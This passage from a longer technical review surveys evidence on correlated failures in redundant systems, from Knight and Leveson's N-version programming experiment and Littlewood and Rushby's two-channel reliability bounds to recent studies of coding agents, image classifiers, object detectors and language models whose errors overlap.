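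Testing can also change how much failures overlap. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood studied how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the pair less diverse. For example, if two teams correct their models against the same test set, both remove the errors that the set reveals and keep those it misses. The remaining failures are rarer, but a larger share of them may be common to both models.

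### Averages and actual pairs

Both formulas average over all the versions that developers might have produced, but a supervisor has to approve two specific versions. An existing program either fails on a given input or handles it, so the pair's failure rate is the share of inputs on which both fail. In the worked example with coinciding hard regions, a typical model fails on a tenth of the hard inputs. Two particular models could fail on non-overlapping tenths and never fail together, or fail on the same tenth and so fail together on 1% of all inputs. The supervisor can't tell from the 0.1% average which pair the builder has.

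Difficulty functions are also practically impossible to measure for a new product. Estimating θ for a single input would require developing many versions and counting how many fail on that input. The formulas are therefore more useful for choosing a design than for approving one. They support varying the method if the alternatives are about equally good, and they rule out multiplying failure rates without evidence of how much the failures overlap.

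Average failure rates can also understate the value of diversity to a cautious supervisor. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which single versions fail once in 1,000 demands on average, but one version in 100 fails more than once in 100 demands. Adding a second version halves the average failure rate, but it lowers the rate that the supervisor can be 99% confident won't be exceeded from one in 100 to one in 1,000. This would happen if good versions all share a few faults, while the extra faults of bad versions seldom coincide. The second version then mainly protects against an unusually bad first one. Whether real development produces this pattern is an empirical question.

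### A simple channel that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is valid again if one channel is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) develops this argument from the case of Sizewell B. The station's main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of errors. Its secondary system does much less and uses fixed wiring instead of software. Either system can shut down the reactor alone.

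Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Their proof is short:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
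3. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, and doesn't depend on which demand arrives. A's failure on this demand is therefore no evidence about it.
5. The two probabilities multiply, and the system fails with probability at most pA × pB.

This case differs from a pair of complex channels at step 4. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so an imperfect B is more likely to fail on it too. But a hard demand cannot create a fault in a channel that has none, so the proof requires no information about difficulty or overlap.

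The bound assumes that pA and pB are known. In practice assessors have to judge both, and a doubt about A may also apply to B. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assuming that such a fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes roughly C + pA × pB. They suggest plausible values of one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for pA and one in 100 for pB, which give a total of two in 100,000, half of it from C. If engineers improved both channels until pA and pB were one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000.

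In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London had the kind of fault that C covers. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that controlled fuel transfer between tanks was giving correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could produce a low-fuel warning, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The simple monitor did not help because the designers had misjudged how to tell whether a computer was healthy.

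### A verified checker or a second network

The result favours a simple checker over a second neural network, at least for assurance. A network that recognises pedestrians will misclassify some images, and its builders know this from their own tests. The probability that it is imperfect is therefore 1, so the bound is pA × 1, no better than for the main channel alone. The second network may still prevent many accidents, but showing this requires evidence of how often both channels fail together, which is hard to measure.

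A checker with a short list of written rules can have a much lower pB because engineers can state exactly what it must do, prove mathematically that the program does it, and examine every part. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby identifies the lack of explicit requirements as a central difficulty with machine learning, since only the training data define what a trained model should do. He proposes monitors that check an aircraft or car against the existing written rules for safe flying or driving.

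Suppose a driving network fails once in 10,000 trials, and assessors judge its checker 99% likely to be perfect. The bound on the system's failure rate is then one in a million trials, before adding C. To show the same rate by testing the whole system, the builder would need three million trials without a failure. But assessors have to justify the 99% through proof and inspection, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assigning such probabilities. If a test later finds one dangerous fault in the checker, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers have to replace the channel.

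"One in a million" also has an unusual meaning here, because it combines a 99% chance that the checker catches every failure with a 1% chance that the car fails as often as it would without a checker. If a maker installs the same checker in a million cars, the 1% chance applies to all of them together. Rushby similarly notes that if assessors are 90% sure that each of ten aircraft types has fault-free software, they should expect one type to have faults.

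The argument is weakest where the checker has to interpret a scene. It is feasible to prove that a program brakes whenever an object is within 20 metres, but much harder to prove that it detects every object. A checker that relies on a neural network for detection cannot plausibly be perfect. Rushby suggests that a monitor could share the main system's sensors but use simpler processing, or none that involves learning. He says such monitors would surely have prevented three fatal crashes of partly automated cars, including one in which an Uber test vehicle failed to detect a woman crossing with a bicycle. That claim is a conjecture that depends on the monitor detecting what the car's own system had not.

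The bound also covers only missed hazards. A checker that braked at every shadow would never miss a hazard and could count as perfect under the proof's definition. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the risk from false alarms separately and ask whether fewer misses justify it.

### What partial dependence does to the claim

That argument doesn't apply to two neural networks that drive a car, so their combined reliability depends on how often they fail together. Suppose that in the opening example the second channel also fails in 10% of the first channel's failures. The pair then fails once in 100,000 trials, which is 1,000 times the claimed rate.

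| Share of A's failures in which B also fails | Pair fails once in | Failure-free trials of the pair needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independence) | 100 million | 300 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 3 million |
| 10% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Testing each channel separately for 30,000 trials establishes only that the pair fails no more often than its better channel. Any further gain in reliability depends on how often the channels fail together, and experiments with both programs and trained models have found that they do so more often than they would if their failures were independent.

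In Gottschalk and colleagues' driving example, the 1% row corresponds to a correlation of 0.01 between the two subsystems' failures. They describe correlations that low as rare in nature. Even at that correlation, the test would grow from 52 million frames to about 37 billion.

Proving separately that the dependence is low would take 300 million trials, the same number that a single channel needed at the start. To restore the original claim, B must fail in no more than one in 10,000 of A's failures. By the 3/p rule, testers would have to observe 30,000 failures of A without B failing in any of them, and A fails only once in 10,000 trials. Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same conclusion through a statistical test of correlation.

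Weaker claims take fewer trials to support. To show that B fails in fewer than 10% of A's failures, testers need only 30 failures of A, or about 300,000 trials. They could collect those failures faster by choosing hard inputs, such as night scenes in rain, but the result would then apply to the mixture of inputs they chose. If fog makes both channels fail and the testers included too little of it, they would underestimate how often the pair fails on the road.

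## Experiments with independently written programs

Nobody can calculate in advance how often two programs will fail on the same input, so researchers have had many programs written for one task and counted the shared failures. These experiments tested *N-version programming*, in which N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The finished system runs all N programs on every input and uses the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began developing the method in 1975, and he and Liming Chen described it in a 1978 paper. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner recommended that separate people repeat each calculation, preferably by different methods.

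Advocates hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Avizienis called this a conjecture, but other claims depended on it. If two programs almost never shared a mistake, testers could run both on huge numbers of inputs and treat every agreement as a correct answer. Each program could also be less reliable than a single program would need to be. Knight and Leveson mention that advocates had even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describes the first experiment designed to test the conjecture.

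### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The task was to write a simplified anti-missile program. It receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for instance, whether any three successive points are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, then each wrote a version in Pascal, with instructions not to discuss the project with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, every programmer received the answer.

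A program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. Each program was tested on a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. The 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, which took 15 computers from May to September 1984. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of these differed from the output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

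The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and two of those inputs each made eight programs fail. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed on about 126 inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Shared teaching at one university cannot explain it either, since programs from Virginia often failed on the same inputs as programs from Irvine.

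In the published counts, a single program failed on 702 inputs in a million, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. That is 54 times fewer failures, but 36 times more than independence predicts. A majority vote of three programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million, where independence predicts about one. A builder who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

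### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected to the experiment over several years. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main criticism was that the students had not really done N-version programming. Avizienis's version of the method strictly isolates the teams, which communicate only with a coordinating team and only in writing. If two programs turn out to have related faults, the stored messages can be searched for leaks between teams. He said the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as he had published it. Their programmers had also put questions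 in writing, and some lived 3,000 miles apart.

Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often, on an average of 0.07% of inputs. The average was 27% in the only UCLA experiment for which the two researchers found a published rate, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been deliberately difficult.

The critics also cited a later UCLA study of six programs, each written in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study counted faults (mistakes in the code) rather than failures (wrong outputs). Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a count of identical faults cannot show whether failures are independent. They added that the UCLA study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their own specification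 was about six pages long and let programmers choose the algorithm.

Joseph objected to how Knight and Leveson defined a failed vote, arguing that if two of three programs give different wrong answers, no answer gets a majority, so the system does not act on a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has still failed if it has to produce a result and cannot. They also reported that a recount with a separate vote on each of the 241 results gave identical figures. That is unsurprising for yes-or-no results, because two programs that get the same result wrong must give the same wrong answer.

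Nobody had settled the main charge by having some teams work under strict rules and others under loose ones on the same task. The finding of dependence held up, however. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. According to Knight and Leveson's summary, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate in that experiment from 0.6% to 0.02%. In a 2001 review of the field, Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability but no agreement on how much.

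### Different mistakes, same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and by their first count about half involved more than one program. Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a program compares only six significant digits. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times.

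In another shared fault, more than one programmer handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in more detail and found that apparently different mistakes also caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution. For example, three points almost in a line could cause errors in one program's angle calculation and another's circle calculation. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are harder than others for every team.

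The finding also weakens the argument for stricter isolation, because isolation cannot make a hard case easier. Brilliant and colleagues judged that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce these failures, but they based this on studying the faults rather than comparing environments.

### The shared specification

Avizienis warned that gaps and ambiguities in a single specification would push otherwise independent teams toward related faults, and he suggested writing two or more specifications from the same user requirements. He and Kelly had tried this with three specifications, one in English and two in more formal notations, and still found 21 related faults in the programs. Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three, so they differed only in form. Any misunderstanding that person had of the task could have entered all three. Another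 group had two specifications written independently and compared them mathematically, which let it repair errors before anyone wrote a program.

Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the shared faults, but their experiment could not have detected an outright error in it. The reference program implemented the same requirements, so a student's program that followed a wrong requirement would have matched it and counted as correct. Two experiments from 2026, described next, also test programs only against the stated task. All these figures therefore leave out cases in which every team correctly implements a mistaken specification.

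### Coding agents repeat the experiment

A coding agent is a language model set up to write, run and correct programs with little human help. Agents make it easy to obtain many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems using 23 models, and had each model write one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed a 200-case entrance test. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered the required file, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

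The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 predicted under independence. Using different languages or agents did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages and 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

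Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions require a program to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. For two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but for a long, flat triangle the circumcircle is much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they do not.

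Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle condition is hard, but its wording has only one reasonable meaning. They found an ambiguity in the conditions about angles. The specification's glossary permits measuring an angle either clockwise or anticlockwise. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the answer in borderline cases under the required six-digit comparison. Some programs written by a Gemini model disagreed with the reference program for this reason, and those programs were arguably not wrong. Knight and Leveson's careful revision had not removed the ambiguity, although it contributed little to the 2026 overlap.

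### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for one program to 130.99 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

But a single program accounts for much of the improvement. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which adds about 218 (10,469/48) to the mean of 387. The published counts imply that without that program, voting would have reduced the mean only from about 173 to about 123. In a vote, the other two programs outvote such an outlier, but a longer entrance test would also have removed it, because a program that fails on 1% of inputs has roughly a one in eight chance of passing 200 random cases and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

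Voting helped much less with the circle error. The counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18. Three programs picked at random have a 31% chance of including at least two of them, in which case the vote fails on all 419 inputs. Voting therefore lowered the 95th percentile only from 429 failures to 419. A short test would not solve this problem either, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases. By the 3/p rule, testers would need about 7,200 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

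The outlier also makes the programs look more independent than they were. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures predicted under independence, because it failed so often. Without it, the prediction falls to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

The table compares the two experiments, using averages worked out from the published counts.

| Failures per million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
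|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Two programs together | 13 | 57 |
| Two together, if independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Vote of three, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs individually failed about half as often as the students' programs, but pairs of them failed together more than four times as often. Voting reduced failures nineteenfold for the students and threefold for the agents. This comparison is rough because the experiments drew their random inputs differently and used different reference programs. Ron and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so another run could produce a different outlier or none. The specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

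### How much of the expected gain appears

A single geometry task is weak evidence about programs in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages with three prompt styles, making five attempts at each combination. The study excluded about 41% of the solutions because they failed at least one of three basic tests.

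They measured the improvement from majority voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Suppose that single programs are fully correct 88% of the time and that independent failures would raise this to 93% for a vote of three. If the vote reaches only 90%, it gains two of the expected five percentage points, or 40%. In the experiment, the share was 43% for three programs and 44% for five.

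Success rates rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These rates seem inconsistent with the paper's other count, in which only about 68% of the included solutions passed every test. The comparisons between different kinds of group are therefore more useful than the rates themselves.

| What the three programs have in common | Share of expected gain when they share it | Share when they differ |
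|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model did the most to reduce the overlap in failures. Varying the prompt among three styles did little, even though one of them asked for an unconventional solution. The choice of models also made a large difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the expected gain in groups of three. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which succeeded 98% of the time.

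The estimate of the expected gain assumes that every test for a problem is equally hard. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from hard tests that most programs fail, and not necessarily from a shared flaw in the models, though a builder loses the benefit in either case. Nogueira and colleagues separately analysed boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, and found more overlap in failures there. On average, about 72% of pairs of faulty programs failed together on those cases significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs.

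They also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same flaw, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A vote can still help with such a flaw if the programs fail on different inputs.

Combining programs helps much less when they fail on the same inputs. On another problem, many programs counted step by step where a short formula would have worked, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, but among those they tested, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Combining programs from different newer models might therefore work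 better, although repeated attempts by any one strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

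## Experiments with models trained on different data

Separately written programs fail together mainly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Trained models face hard inputs too, but they also learn mistakes from their training data, and a builder can give each model different data. In image recognition experiments, using different data has reduced shared failures much less than it would if accidents of the data caused most mistakes. In that case, the models would fail almost independently.

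Many of these experiments measure the correlation between two models' errors. Each model scores 1 for every input it gets wrong and 0 for every input it gets right, and the correlation is calculated between the two lists of scores. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same inputs. For two models that each fail on a share p of inputs, a correlation of ρ means that when one fails, the other also fails with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)p. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.5, the second model fails on about half of the inputs the first one gets wrong, so both fail on about 0.5% of all inputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

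### Separate halves of one data set

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on two tasks, recognising handwritten letters and sorting colour photographs into ten classes of animals and machines. The pairs differed in whether the two networks had the same training images or separate ones, whether they had the same architecture or the second had an extra layer, and whether they used the same rules for drawing their random starting values. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

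Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference, so the table averages over them and compares only the training images. The last two columns follow from the published averages if the networks in a pair are about equally accurate.

| Task and training images | Each network wrong on | Correlation of errors | Both wrong on | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
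| Letters, same images | 8.9% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, separate images | 10.3% | 0.58 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, same images | 27.8% | 0.74 | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Photographs, separate images | 33.8% | 0.65 | 26.1% | 11.4% |

Training on separate images lowered the correlation, but statistical tests still rejected independence in every case. It also made the networks less accurate, so the share of images that both networks got wrong hardly changed for letters and rose for photographs. The loss of accuracy is odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on half the data to keep the comparison fair, and networks trained on either half should be about equally accurate. A supervisor who looked only at the correlation would have seen an improvement, even though joint failures did not fall.

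Eckhardt and Lee's model helps to interpret the correlation that remained. Two networks trained on the same images are both affected by chance features of that sample, such as a shortage of capital Qs with a particular tail. Networks trained on separate random samples don't have these features in common, so their remaining correlation comes from images that are hard for any network trained this way. On this interpretation, chance features of the sample explain only about a fifth of the original correlation for letters and about a tenth for photographs.

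In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the correlation should disappear among equally hard inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to check this by sorting the test images into eight equal groups according to how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain group, networks trained on separate images had a correlation of about 0.25. In the most certain group it was about 1, so on the few images that one network got wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. This does not refute the model, because uncertainty is only a rough substitute for difficulty. Some of those confident errors may also be on images with no clear right answer, such as a pen stroke that could be a lower-case l or a capital I.

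The researchers also tried to train networks to fail differently, by adding a penalty when one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. A heavy penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. When they trained five networks together under a heavy penalty, the worst one recognised only 39% of letters, and the weaker networks often failed on the same ones.

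### Different designs

Adding one layer to a small network is a minor change, so that experiment is weak evidence about networks that work in very different ways. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) compared a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a support vector machine (which places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest examples) on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. All three learned from the same 60,000 images.

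The network was wrong on 109 images, the forest on 293 and the support vector machine on 296. The network and the forest were both wrong on 82 images, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three models was wrong on 193 images, compared with about 15 expected if all errors were independent. The vote was worse than the network alone because the two weaker models shared 170 errors and outvoted the network whenever it was right on one of those images.

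Machida then compared three neural networks of different designs. All three were wrong on only 29 images, compared with 66 for the three algorithms. But the published counts imply that a majority vote would be wrong on 90 images, and the best of these networks was wrong on 89. At least one of the three networks was usually right, but a majority vote fails when only one is.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) found a similar result with more accurate networks. They trained three network designs on the same images of German traffic signs and tested them on 6,315 others. The best network was wrong on about 118 signs and a majority vote on about 134. If the networks had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on at most about 19. The vote was also handicapped because the system used the weakest network's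 answer when all three disagreed.

A different rule did better by averaging the probabilities that the networks gave to each possible sign, with more weight for networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes. It reduced the errors to about 101, and the most dangerous ones, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80, from 17 for the best network to 11. The gain was small, and it depended on knowing beforehand which networks to give more weight.

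Voting can help more when the output has many parts. In *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), three networks trained on the same data marked which pixels of a camera image showed the track ahead of a train. A vote on each pixel produced a more accurate outline than the best single network on 32% of 2,328 test images, and a less accurate one than the worst network on only 13 images. In one image, all three networks marked extra track to the left of the real one, but on different pixels, so the vote removed it. The study does not report how often the networks were wrong on the same pixels, so readers cannot compare its result with what independent errors would produce.

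Nagao and Machida's *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) is the most recent of these studies and covers the widest range of designs. It tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. A detector has to find each object and draw a box around it, and the study counts both missed objects and reports of objects that aren't there as errors. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, and the other four had different designs.

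For each of the 21 possible pairs of detectors, Nagao and Machida report how often at least one was right and how often both were. These figures can be used to calculate how often both were wrong, and the highest rate that would be possible if their failures were independent. Two YOLO versions were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, compared with at most 3.6% under independence. FCOS and SSD, which have quite different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%, compared with at most 3.9%. Part of the difference between the two pairs may come from false alarms. If only one detector reports an object that isn't there, the study counts this as an error that the other avoided, so two detectors can look diverse because their false alarms differ, even if they miss the same objects.

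A voting rule can at best be right on every object that at least one detector gets right, and actual votes achieved less. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output on a standard scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and placing the boxes accurately. The best single detector scored 0.588, while the best of the 35 possible groups of three scored 0.571 by majority vote. A group of four reached 0.609 under a rule that accepted any object reported by at least two of them, but adding a fifth detector, the weakest of the five, lowered the score to 0.559.

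Unlike these studies, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) varied the training data. It compared image-recognition models that differed in data set, training settings, architecture or general training method, and found that the more differently two models had been trained, the less their errors overlapped. Combining two models that were each right on about 76.5% of images raised accuracy to 83.4%. Because the two were about equally accurate, they avoided the problem in Machida's first experiment, where weak models outvoted a strong one.

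### Different views of the same object

Models can also receive different inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits to five different angles and trained one network on each view. The average correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all received the same flat images of letters.

Voting also helped more when the networks had different views. On letters, where all five networks had the same view, one network was right 91% of the time, and at least three of five were right 92% of the time. Independent failures would have raised this to about 99.4%, so voting achieved about an eighth of the gain expected from independence. (Gottschalk and colleagues print 96% instead of 99.4%, which does not follow from the accuracy they give.) On the rotated digits, where the five networks had different views,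 one network was right about 75% of the time and a majority of five 82% of the time. Independence would have given about 90%, so voting achieved about half of the expected gain.

The two tasks are not directly comparable, because the digit networks had fewer training examples and were much weaker. Two digit networks were both wrong on about 11% of digits, compared with about 6% for two letter networks, despite the lower correlation. The views also differed far more than those of two cameras on a car. The researchers chose the angles from a range of 20 to 180 degrees, and a digit nearly edge-on from one direction can be readable from another.

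Cameras placed close together help much less. Nagao and Machida mounted five cameras in a row at the front of the simulated car, 30 cm apart, and ran the same detector on each image. The share of objects that the detector got wrong in every image fell from 19.4% with one camera to 15.5% with two and 9.7% with all five. In this test, keeping one camera and adding a second detector of a different design reduced the share about as much as adding four cameras did, to 9.6%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the outer cameras, because the researchers scored every camera against the objects visible from the central one.

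The easiest option is to alter the input artificially. Machida gave one network each digit four times: unchanged, shifted by two pixels, rotated by 20 degrees and with added noise. The network misread 109 of the unchanged digits, but only 43 digits in all four versions. However, it read all four versions correctly for only 90% of digits, so a comparator would have raised many alarms. On Belgian traffic signs, a network of the same kind misread three of 45 stop signs, and it misread the same three in every altered version.

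### Comparing the forms of difference

The next table puts the image experiments on one scale. The figures for flat digits and simulated driving are estimates from published counts, and the driving figures are also based on the assumption that both detectors have the same error rate.

| What differed between two models | Task | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values, or one extra layer | Letters | 0.71 |
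| Training images, from separate halves of one set | Letters | 0.58 |
| Neural network design | Flat digits | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Learning algorithm | Flat digits | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Viewing angle, with a network trained for each | Rotated digits | 0.24 |
| Camera position, 30 cm apart, same detector | Simulated driving | About 0.75 |
| Version within one detector family | Simulated driving | About 0.7 |
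| Detector family | Simulated driving | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Only rows from the same task can be ranked against each other. In the letter task, separate training images helped more than a slightly different architecture. In simulated driving, a detector from another family usually helped much more than a newer version of the same detector or a nearby camera. But error correlations between families varied widely. SSD's errors had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of FCOS and about 0.6 with those of the YOLO versions, so a rule that only required detectors from different families could still allow a pair whose errors overlap heavily.

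The table has no row for two separately collected data sets, or for two different sensors such as a camera and a radar. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues give some support for using separate data sets, though their most different models varied in several ways at once. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their rotated digits do not settle the question for different sensors. Designers of self-driving cars rely most on these two forms of difference, but the experiments here do not measure their effect.

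Even the lowest correlations are too high to justify multiplying failure rates. With a correlation of 0.2, two models that each fail once in 10,000 inputs would fail together about once in 50,000. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that correlations like those they measured would reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most. The networks they tested fail far more often than a car's vision system could be allowed to, and these experiments don't show whether rarer failures overlap more or less.

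### Language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models on questions from two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. The models' errors were substantially correlated, even though developers differ in architecture, training methods and at least some of their data. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

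A comparator cannot detect an error when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose each of two models is wrong on 10% of questions, and both are wrong on 5%. If their wrong answers match in 60% of those shared errors, the comparator passes a wrong answer on 3% of all questions, which is three in ten of the first model's errors. If the models failed independently and chose at random among three wrong options, it would miss only one in 30.

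Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A buyer who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than expected, even if the models come from rival companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. This adjustment is needed because two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of questions, however different their mistakes are. The researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When language models graded other models' answers, they also favoured models that made mistakes similar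 to their own. This is a problem whenever one language model checks another, because the checker may be most lenient towards the model whose errors it is least able to detect.

Models can become more similar without failing together more often. Suppose every model fails on the same 2% of questions. Two weak models that each fail independently on 18% of the remaining questions are both wrong on about 5% of all questions, and each shares about a quarter of its errors with the other. Two strong models that each fail independently on only 1% of the remaining questions are both wrong on about 2% of all questions, but each shares about two-thirds of its errors with the other. The strong pair is safer, although adding a second model helps it less.

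The evidence is also mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found less overlap for stronger models in their programming-contest experiment, which judged complete programs, while the leaderboard studies mostly judged answers to multiple-choice questions. Newer models have since replaced those that Kim, Goel and their colleagues tested, so the figures from those studies are better evidence of a pattern than of how much today's models overlap.

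### Where shared errors come from

Some inputs lack the information that a model needs. One railway test image shows a dark tunnel in which the track is barely visible. One network found no track, and the other two found only parts of it. More training images might have helped somewhat, but no training can recover a rail that the camera did not record. All models that use the same sensor share this kind of error.

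Wrong labels are another source of shared errors. People usually label the images that a model learns from. If two companies buy labels from the same supplier, both sets may follow the same mistaken instruction, such as to ignore people sitting on the ground, and both models will then learn to ignore them. If the same supplier also labels the test images, the test will count this behaviour as correct and the shared error will not show up.

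Wrong labels in a test set can also make models' failures look more correlated than they are. If 0.5% of the test labels are wrong, two perfect models will both appear to fail on those images, with a correlation of 1. This matters most for accurate models, because label errors may account for a large part of their few apparent failures. Testers therefore need to check shared errors by hand before concluding that the models are alike.

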